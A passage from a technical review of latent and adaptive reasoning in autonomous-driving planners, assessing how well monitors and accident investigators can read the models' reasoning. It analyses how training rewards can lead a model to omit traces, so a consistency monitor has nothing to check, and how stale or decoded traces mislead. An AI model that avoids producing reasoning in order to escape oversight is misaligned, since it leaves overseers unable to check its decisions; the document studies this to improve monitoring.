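In latent reasoning, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes it, the model skips the word and passes the vector on directly:

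$$x_{t+1}=h_t$$

After a set number of these steps, the model generates its answer, which in driving is the path. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more information than one word picked from 150,000, which carries at most about 17 bits. The vector can include exact distances or uncertainty between two manoeuvres, but it leaves a monitor with no words to read.

*LaST-VLA* (2026) reports that training the vectors only on the quality of the path made planning worse, and Guo and Su describe such vectors as degenerating into trivial content. Most driving models therefore use training to constrain what the vectors represent. *LaST-VLA* matches them to the outputs of existing models of 3D geometry and physical motion. OneVL trains them so that one decoder can produce a written explanation from them and another can produce future camera frames. *ColaVLA* (2025) condenses the scene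 into vectors for driving strategies, and the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives "yield" and "bypass" as examples of these strategies.

*GeoVLDrive* (2026) ties its hidden vectors to the future shape of the scene, a meta-action, and the motion of at most one key road user. With a suitable decoder, the vectors could show which road user mattered most, which a picture cannot do. However, they would reflect which road user was labeled as key in the training data, and the planned path might depend on a different one.

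A network may use a vector for something other than what its developers tied it to. *ColaVLA* names its four stages "understand", "recognize", "rethink" and "decide", but these names describe the designers' intentions.

### Candidate actions and their consequences

Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner from NVIDIA and the University of Texas called LCDrive. It tries out movements before choosing a path:

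1. The model summarises the recent motion of nearby road users in two vectors.
2. It proposes one second of driving, as ten action tokens from the same vocabulary as the final path.
3. It predicts two vectors that summarise where the other road users would be, relative to the car, during that second.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the proposal covers five seconds.
5. It generates a second proposal in the same way.
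6. It outputs the final path of 6.4 seconds, with access to both proposals and the camera images.

To make the training targets for the predicted vectors, Tan and colleagues took the recorded positions of the other road users and recalculated them relative to where each proposal would have put the car. The other road users therefore never react to the proposal. If a proposal has the car push into a gap, the driver behind keeps moving as recorded, even if a real driver would have braked.

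Tan and colleagues compared LCDrive with a text-reasoning model from the Alpamayo-R1 team on 23,758 clips. They averaged the results over six sampled paths per clip.

| Reasoning | RL | ADE | Left the road within 5 s | Collided within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.762 m | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Text | No | 1.650 m | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Vectors | No | 1.668 m | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Vectors | Yes | 1.626 m | 3.3% | 0.8% |

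Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors both worked better than no reasoning, but the comparison between them is uneven because the text model was trained on over 100 times as much driving data and only the vector model had reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the vector model did slightly worse than the text model on every measure in the table.

In the paper's results, the text model had a lower error than LCDrive in 9 of 15 types of scene, including following a vehicle, reacting to a vehicle cutting in and changing lanes, though the paper also states that LCDrive had the lower error in every type. Across the 14 specific types of scene, the two models had almost the same average error, 1.78 metres. LCDrive's overall lead comes from the remaining category, general driving, which makes up 30% of the clips. Vectors that predict other road users should help most in interactions,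 so these results only weakly support the claim that such vectors suit driving better than words.

The claim of faster inference is also doubtful. LCDrive's standard setting generates 120 reasoning tokens, while the text model averages 71.8, and Tan and colleagues report no inference times. Settings with 24 tokens still performed better than no reasoning, but in those tests LCDrive received the true positions of other road users.

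The vectors appear to affect the path, because the model's error before reinforcement learning fell from 1.668 to 1.268 metres when it received vectors made from the true positions instead of its own predictions.

The evidence that the model uses its proposals is less clear. In a version with true positions, the final path was on average 0.58 metres from the nearer proposal, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the model uses and refines its proposals. But the two proposals were only 0.35 metres apart, so a third path generated from the same images without using the proposals might also have ended up close to them. Replacing the proposals with those from another scene would show whether the final path follows them.

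A monitor could read the proposals because they use the same action tokens as the path. For example, it could check whether the proposals included braking before the model chose to continue, which a one-sentence trace rarely shows. The predicted positions of other road users are harder to read because LCDrive has no decoder for them. The paper's illustrations therefore show recorded positions from the version that is given the ground truth. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that the predictions can't be easily recovered.

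### Recovering text from the vectors

One way to make hidden vectors readable is to train a model to translate them into text. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a general vision-language model both to answer questions using hidden vectors and to convert those vectors into a written chain of reasoning. The same network does both jobs, whereas an earlier system needed a separate decoder for each step. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026), a robot model, uses a small language model for the translation. In the paper's examples, the decoded text gives the stage of the task, the location of the objects and the next step.

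If a car translated its planner's vectors into text only on request, the planner wouldn't have to wait for the text, and an error in the wording couldn't affect the path. An investigator could translate the vectors after an accident, provided the car had stored them.

But the translator learns from reference explanations, so its output has the same weakness as other traces. In the earlier crossing example, the planner brakes only because the car ahead does, but its training labels cite the pedestrian. For the translator to reproduce those labels, training has to put information about the pedestrian into the vectors, whether or not the planned path depends on it. The decoded sentence would then accurately describe what the vectors contain but still give the wrong reason for braking.

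If the translator also receives the camera images, it may ignore the vectors and explain the scene from the images alone. An auditor can test this by giving the translator images from one scene and vectors from another. If the text describes the scene in the images, it is not a report of the vectors. If the text matches the vectors instead, the auditor can alter them until the stated reason changes, then check whether the planned path also changes.

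Some developers use text only during training. The survey of latent world models describes VERDI, which builds a vision-language model's reasoning into a planner's internal features and adds no computation while the car drives. Xiaomi's *OneVL* does something similar with its two decoders. According to its model card, earlier latent methods were consistently less accurate than written reasoning because vectors trained only on language captured abstract labels rather than how a scene develops. OneVL runs as fast as a model that outputs only the answer, so the decoders evidently stay off in normal use. A monitor in the car gets no text from such a design, although an auditor with the decoders could still produce some.

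A probe is a small network that developers train to extract one kind of information from an already trained model's internal state. *DualCoT-VLA* uses one to recover a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the image, and treats its success as confirmation that the model has absorbed spatial reasoning. The result is better evidence that the vectors contain depth information than that the model reasons with it. The vectors come from camera images, which contain many clues to depth, and the robot's movements might not depend on that information. A car's monitor could compare such a map with lidar measurements, but it is uncertain whether this would help, since Advani and colleagues found no clear benefit from internal states once their monitor had the planned path and the car's motion.

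### XPENG's production system

XPENG (2025) announced a second-generation driving model, VLA 2.0, that eliminates what the company calls the "language translation" step. The model converts camera images into "implicit tokens" and then into actions. XPENG said it could train the model on unannotated driving videos, using nearly 100 million clips. The following March, XPENG (2026) said removing the intermediate layers improved efficiency and response speed. The trade publication Gasgoo, in *XPENG VLA, Can Also Generate Revenue*, adds that translating images into language uses computing power and risks losing information.

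By June, XPENG (2026) had put VLA 2.0 into mass production as a driver-assistance system. The company has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that writes its reasoning, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The system still uses language. XPENG says VLA 2.0 incorporates *X-Foresight* (2026), a model that accepts language instructions and predicts the car's actions along with a top-down view and future camera images. According to Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, an upgrade also lets passengers give the car spoken commands. Neither use provides a reason for the planned path.

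*X-Mind* plans from its sketch, but *X-Foresight* predicts the scene and the actions jointly, so agreement between its picture and the path may come from shared features, as with a reasoning trace. XPENG presents *X-Mind* as a way to show the intermediate steps behind a decision, and calls interpretability critical for tuning the software, building users' trust and speeding up improvements. It describes *X-Foresight*, but not *X-Mind*, as part of the production system.

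Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace hardly changed its path, so a monitor would lose little information about how the planner chose the path if a trace like that were replaced with images or hidden vectors. The larger loss is that the monitor could no longer check whether the trace contradicts the path. Most of the unsafe paths that Yu and colleagues found contradicted their traces, and such contradictions can be a useful signal even if the text has no influence on the path. An investigator would also lose the planner's stated reason, which is sometimes the only hint that the car braked for something that wasn't there.

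A sketch could make up for part of this. If the planner drew an obstacle that didn't exist, the sketch would show it at a specific place, which a monitor could check with another sensor. A written trace such as "slow down for the animal" may not give a location. The sketch would not show that the planner prefers progress to caution, but few written traces do either.

This replacement may not last. *X-Mind* needs labelled positions, lanes and lights to learn its sketches, and XPENG's researchers describe this as a bottleneck. They plan to explore training on raw sensor data or on unsupervised internal representations of how a scene develops. A monitor could still read predicted camera images, but unsupervised vectors would give it no sentence or scene to check.

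## Planning steps that come with no fresh trace

Many planners still write readable reasoning, but only for some of their decisions. Some pair a fast planner, which drives the car, with a slow language model that advises it intermittently. Others use one model that writes its reasoning in some scenes and outputs a path directly in others. In both designs, most paths may come without a new explanation, and the traces' value to a monitor depends on which paths lack one.

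### A slow model that advises a fast planner

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* calls the two-part design a dual system. In DriveVLM-Dual, an early example, a large vision-language model predicts coarse waypoints, while a smaller conventional pipeline detects objects, plans the motion and refines those waypoints (*ETA*, 2025). *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists Senna among the systems whose language model instead outputs decisions, called meta-actions, to guide a separate planner.

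The slow model doesn't have to run all the time. In *FASIONAD* (2024), the fast part generates several paths and picks one, and an estimate of its uncertainty determines whether the system calls the language model. *FASIONAD++* (2025) keeps this trigger, and its slow model returns a description of the planning situation and a high-level plan. In LeapAD, another system that *ETA* describes, GPT-4 reasons only after the fast part has failed, so its text explains past failures.

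Several newer systems pass on internal vectors rather than words. *ASSCG* (2026) keeps a vector from the language model in a buffer. At each step, a gate reuses the stored vector, replaces it with a new one or bypasses it. Inside the fast planner, the advice $h$ and the current scene $s$ combine roughly as

$$s_{\text{new}}=\text{Attention}(s)+g\cdot\text{Attention}(h)$$

where $g$ is a learned weight. If $g$ is close to zero, the advice barely affects the path, however sensible it is.

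In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a slow model with 7 billion parameters processes the navigation instructions and past images. A small action network combines the slow model's internal cache with the newest camera frame and outputs waypoints in 32 milliseconds. *AutoMoT* (2026) puts the slow model and the fast planner in one network and runs them at different rates. In both systems, the fast planner can use what the slow model has computed before the slow model has written a sentence. If the slow model also writes text, the fast planner may never receive it. Tang and colleagues warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

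### Comparing an old trace with a new path

Suppose a fast planner outputs ten paths a second, and a slow model takes two seconds to write each trace and then starts the next. One path in 20 comes with a newly finished trace, so coverage is 5%. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car travels 30 metres between traces.

Each trace is also two seconds out of date when it arrives, because the model wrote it from images captured before it began writing. Just before the next trace replaces it, those images are almost four seconds old and the car has travelled nearly 60 metres.

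Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead, just after the slow model has received its images. The model writes "Keep speed because the road ahead is clear". If the fast planner brakes for the pedestrian, the path contradicts the trace and a consistency monitor raises a false alarm. If the planner keeps its speed, the path matches the trace and the monitor misses the error.

A car that keeps its speed reaches the pedestrian 2.7 seconds after they step out, but the first trace that could mention them arrives after about four seconds.

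Developers have found ways to make old advice less harmful to the planner. In *SWIFT* (2026), the slow branch predicts far enough ahead to cover the time between updates plus the measured delay. This keeps the advice relevant until the next update, but it doesn't give a monitor any newer text.

### Models that skip their own reasoning

In an adaptive planner, the same network can produce a path with or without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained AutoVLA on examples of both. In fast mode, the text is a short, fixed template indicating that the scene needs no reasoning. In slow mode, the model describes the scene, important objects, other road users' intentions and the right action. Planning takes an average of 1.07 seconds in fast mode and 10.5 seconds in slow mode.

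The model in *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) either fills in a reasoning field or leaves it empty. In *STEER* (2026), the first output token determines whether the model reasons. The Counterfactual VLA of Peng and colleagues always writes its timed meta-actions, then outputs either "Action:" followed by the path, or "Thinking:" followed by a critique and revised meta-actions. A monitor therefore always has a stated manoeuvre from this model, but usually no reason for it.

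How often these models reason varies widely:

| Planner | Condition | Steps with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Before reinforcement learning | About 30% (estimate) |
| | After reinforcement learning | About 3% (estimate) |
| AdaThinkDrive | Simple scenes | 16% |
| | Challenging scenes | 96% |
| Counterfactual VLA, without route information | First training round | 15% |
| | Second training round | 8% |
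| Counterfactual VLA, with route information | First training round | 22% |
| | Second training round | 12% |
| STEER | End of training | 64% |

The AutoVLA estimates come from its run times. If a share $s$ of plans uses the slow mode, the average time in seconds is

$$1.07(1-s)+10.5s$$

*Devil is in Narrow Policy* reports average times of 3.95 seconds before reinforcement learning and 1.31 seconds after it, which give values for $s$ of about 30% and 3%. These estimates assume that each mode took the same time before and after training. If training also shortened the slow mode's reasoning, the second value would be somewhat higher.

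Skipping reasoning on some steps saves time and can also raise benchmark scores. On NAVSIM, the model in *STEER* scored 91.2 when it could choose whether to reason, 90.8 when it had to reason every time and 89.9 when it never could. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with separately trained models, which scored 90.3, 88.9 and 88.3 in the same order. A developer who wants the best benchmark score therefore has no reason to make the model produce a trace at every step.

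### Missed hazards and missing traces

Average coverage is the share of all planning steps that come with a fresh trace. Coverage on dangerous steps matters more for safety, and it can be much lower. An adaptive model that skips reasoning when a scene seems easy may also skip it when it fails to detect a hazard, because the scene still seems easy, so the planner's worst mistakes can occur on steps with no trace.

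The table shows this with invented numbers for 100,000 planning steps, of which 1,000 involve a hazard.

| Steps | Number | With a trace | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| Model detects the hazard | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Model misses the hazard | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Planned path is unsafe | 200 | 55 | 27.5% |

Here the planned path is unsafe in 180 of the steps where the model misses the hazard and in 20 of the steps where it detects the hazard. A monitor that needs a trace can't check 145 of these 200 unsafe paths, even though coverage across all 1,000 hazardous steps is 80%. Giving every unsafe path a trace would raise average coverage by less than 0.15 percentage points, so a developer can't detect the problem from the average.

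The most direct evidence comes from *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts objects into the path of driving models to test whether they react. In these tests, AutoVLA always used its fast mode and produced the same generic text for every sample. Its coverage was therefore zero in scenes made to be dangerous. A program that only checked whether the text field was empty would have reported full coverage, because the fast mode fills that field with its template.

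This extreme result doesn't apply to every adaptive planner. Peng and colleagues found that their model reasoned more often in scenes with larger path errors. It rarely produced a critique when following another vehicle, but did so much more often during lane changes and turns, and around pedestrians or cyclists. The decision to reason evidently depends on difficulty. But the average reasoning rate for pedestrian scenes can be high even if the model skips reasoning whenever it fails to detect a visible pedestrian.

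The figures for AdaThinkDrive have a similar limit. Luo and colleagues classified scenes by whether the car was near a road boundary and whether an object might influence its driving. They called scenes with neither condition simple and scenes with both challenging. An ordinary drive behind another car on a narrow street could count as challenging, so the 96% measures coverage in complicated scenes rather than dangerous ones.

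Published results don't settle how unsafe a model's paths are on the steps where it chooses to skip reasoning. Luo and colleagues report scores by difficulty level, and *STEER* tests the same model with reasoning always on and always off. With reasoning off, 3.5% of its paths left the drivable area, compared with 3.0% with reasoning on and 2.9% when it could choose. Neither paper gives the rate of unsafe paths for only the steps where the model chose to skip reasoning.

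*STEER* reports that the model picks the mode that gives the better path 81.1% of the time. The average loss from wrong choices is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average could come from many tiny losses, or from the score falling from 1 to 0 in 1.8% of scenes, as it can when a path leads to a collision. The paper lists rare errors with large losses among the questions still to study.

### How training sets the switch

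AutoVLA's reward during reinforcement learning is its driving score minus a penalty for long reasoning:

$$r=r_{\text{driving}}-\lambda\, r_{\text{length}}$$

The penalty discourages reasoning unless reasoning improves the driving score enough to outweigh it. This can lead the model to miss hazards that it can't detect without reasoning. Suppose 1,000 scenes look alike to the model, but one contains a hazard that it would find only by reasoning. Reasoning would raise the driving score by 0.5 in that scene and by nothing in the other 999, an average gain of 0.0005. If the penalty is larger than that, the best policy is to skip reasoning in all 1,000.

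Luo and colleagues directly reward the model's choice of whether to reason. In a scene labelled simple, attempts without reasoning earn an extra point by default. The point goes instead to attempts with reasoning only if they score higher on average, their average exceeds 0.9, and they outnumber the attempts without reasoning.

The last condition can prevent training from correcting a wrong label. Suppose a scene labelled simple contains a hazard, and the model makes 12 attempts. Three use reasoning and have an average driving score of 0.95, while nine skip it and average 0.5. The reasoning attempts are better but outnumbered, so the extra point goes to the attempts that skip reasoning. Counting only these two rewards, attempts that skip reasoning average 1.5 and those that use it average 0.95. Training then makes reasoning even rarer in that scene.

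*STEER* uses no difficulty labels or length penalty. In scenes where the model is uncertain whether to reason, it makes the model try both with and without reasoning and favours the mode with the higher reward. The model's use of reasoning rose from 50% to 64% during this training, which suggests that a model can learn to reason more often if the reward doesn't discourage it.

When the model reasons, 80% of its reward depends on the path score, 10% on the format and 10% on whether the trace matches the path. When it skips reasoning, 90% depends on the path score and 10% on the format. If both modes give a path with the same score $P$ and the format is correct, reasoning earns more only when

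$$0.8P+0.1+0.1C>0.9P+0.1,\quad\text{or}\quad C>P$$

where $C$ is the share of attempts in which the trace and path agree. If the paths score 0.9, reasoning pays only if agreement exceeds 90%. The model can therefore avoid contradictions by not writing a trace, which leaves a consistency monitor with nothing to compare. For a path that scores only 0.3, reasoning pays as soon as agreement exceeds 30%, so the same rule can encourage traces beside bad paths. The agreement term has a small weight, and the paper doesn't measure its effect on the choice of mode.

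Supervised training can also lower coverage unintentionally. *STEER*'s training data had two answers for every scene, one with reasoning and one without. Standard training still gave reasoning an average probability of only 26.6%, because it favoured the shorter answer. Correcting for length and balancing the first token raised this to 49.1%.

Peng and colleagues come closer to training a model to reason about its blind spots. They selected scenes in which the model's path was poor but improved when they supplied the correct meta-actions, then added critiques of those scenes to the training data. A scene could qualify if, for example, the model missed a pedestrian for whom the human driver braked. But a second round of this training nearly halved the reasoning rate and hardly changed the collision rate (1.77% before, 1.74% after).

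A model can reason on more steps without losing much accuracy, though. When Peng and colleagues added critiques for every labelled scene, the model reasoned on 67% of steps instead of 22%. The error of the closest of six paths rose from 0.67 to 0.68 metres, while the average error fell from 1.46 to 1.42 metres. The main drawback was longer output, which grew from 126 to 191 tokens.

### What an accident log would need

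Staff of Xiaomi's car division co-wrote *AdaThinkDrive*, and researchers at the carmaker Li Auto co-wrote *STEER*. Both papers describe benchmark models, and *STEER* takes 5.1 seconds per plan on a data-centre graphics card, so neither paper shows what production cars use or record.

A log that records only text and paths could mislead an investigator if the car's trace is intermittent. In the pedestrian example, the log would pair "the road ahead is clear" with the path that hit the pedestrian. The investigator might conclude that the planner had failed to detect the pedestrian, even though the slow model wrote that sentence from images captured before the pedestrian stepped out.

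To prevent this, the log should record when the images behind each trace were captured. For an adaptive model, it should also record the chosen mode and the probability of reasoning. For a system like *ASSCG*, it should include the weight $g$ and whether the planner reused, replaced or bypassed the stored advice. With the stored inputs and the model weights, an investigator could also force the model to reason about a step where it had skipped reasoning. The new trace would help show whether the model could detect the hazard, but the original path did not depend on that trace.

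### Getting traces for dangerous steps

A developer could force reasoning on a random sample of steps. Because the model doesn't choose the sample, an auditor can use it to estimate how often the model fails to mention hazards on steps where it normally skips reasoning. With a 5% sample, the 200 missed hazards in the earlier table would yield about ten forced traces, so the auditor would need a lot of driving data. The sample is less useful to a monitor in the car, because if a hazard lasts for 20 plans, the chance of forcing at least one trace is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and the trace may still arrive too late.

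Forced reasoning can also make the driving worse. It lowered *STEER*'s score by only 0.4 points, but it made the paths from Peng and colleagues' model clearly worse. In one of their examples of faulty reasoning, a sensible plan kept the car in its lane, but the critique recommended an unnecessary lane change. A developer could avoid this risk by generating the trace separately and having the car follow the model's ordinary path. The trace would then be evidence of what the model can detect, but not of why it chose that path.

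A separate hazard detector, such as one that uses lidar, would be a better trigger for use in the car. It could trigger a trace whenever an object is in the car's way, even if the planner's uncertainty is low. *FASIONAD*'s trigger depends on that uncertainty, so it can fail when the planner misses a pedestrian and is still confident. In robotics research, *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) triggers reasoning based on estimated task complexity and leaves the underlying model unchanged, so developers may be able to add such a trigger without retraining the planner.

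An emergency trace has to be short, so *CAR-VLA* (2026) uses brief, hazard-focused reasoning in high-risk scenes and saves detailed reasoning for complex but low-risk scenes. This gives a monitor some text when it is most useful, provided that the system recognises the risk, but the text may still be wrong. When *ReactBench-AD* inserted stationary cars into the road, Alpamayo 1.5's trace most often changed to an instruction to keep its distance, which suggests that the model usually failed to recognise that the cars were not moving.

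Once an independent detector has found the hazard, a monitor can also check the planned path against it directly. This is faster than waiting for a trace and covers every planning step.

Time stamps add little overhead and would keep a monitor from comparing a new path with an old trace. In the two-second example, though, a monitor that rejected every trace generated from images more than one second old would have no traces left. The monitor could instead store the path planned from the same images as the trace and compare the two. That comparison is fair, but its result arrives two seconds after the car begins to follow the path.

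Developers could also have the planner write a short label on every step and a full explanation only on some, as Counterfactual VLA already does. A label such as "keep speed" would let a monitor check the stated manoeuvre against both the path and an independently detected pedestrian, even when the model gives no reason for the manoeuvre. Other methods could reduce the time needed to generate longer traces. *BLUE* (2026) describes FastDriveCoT, which generates the parts of a structured explanation in parallel.
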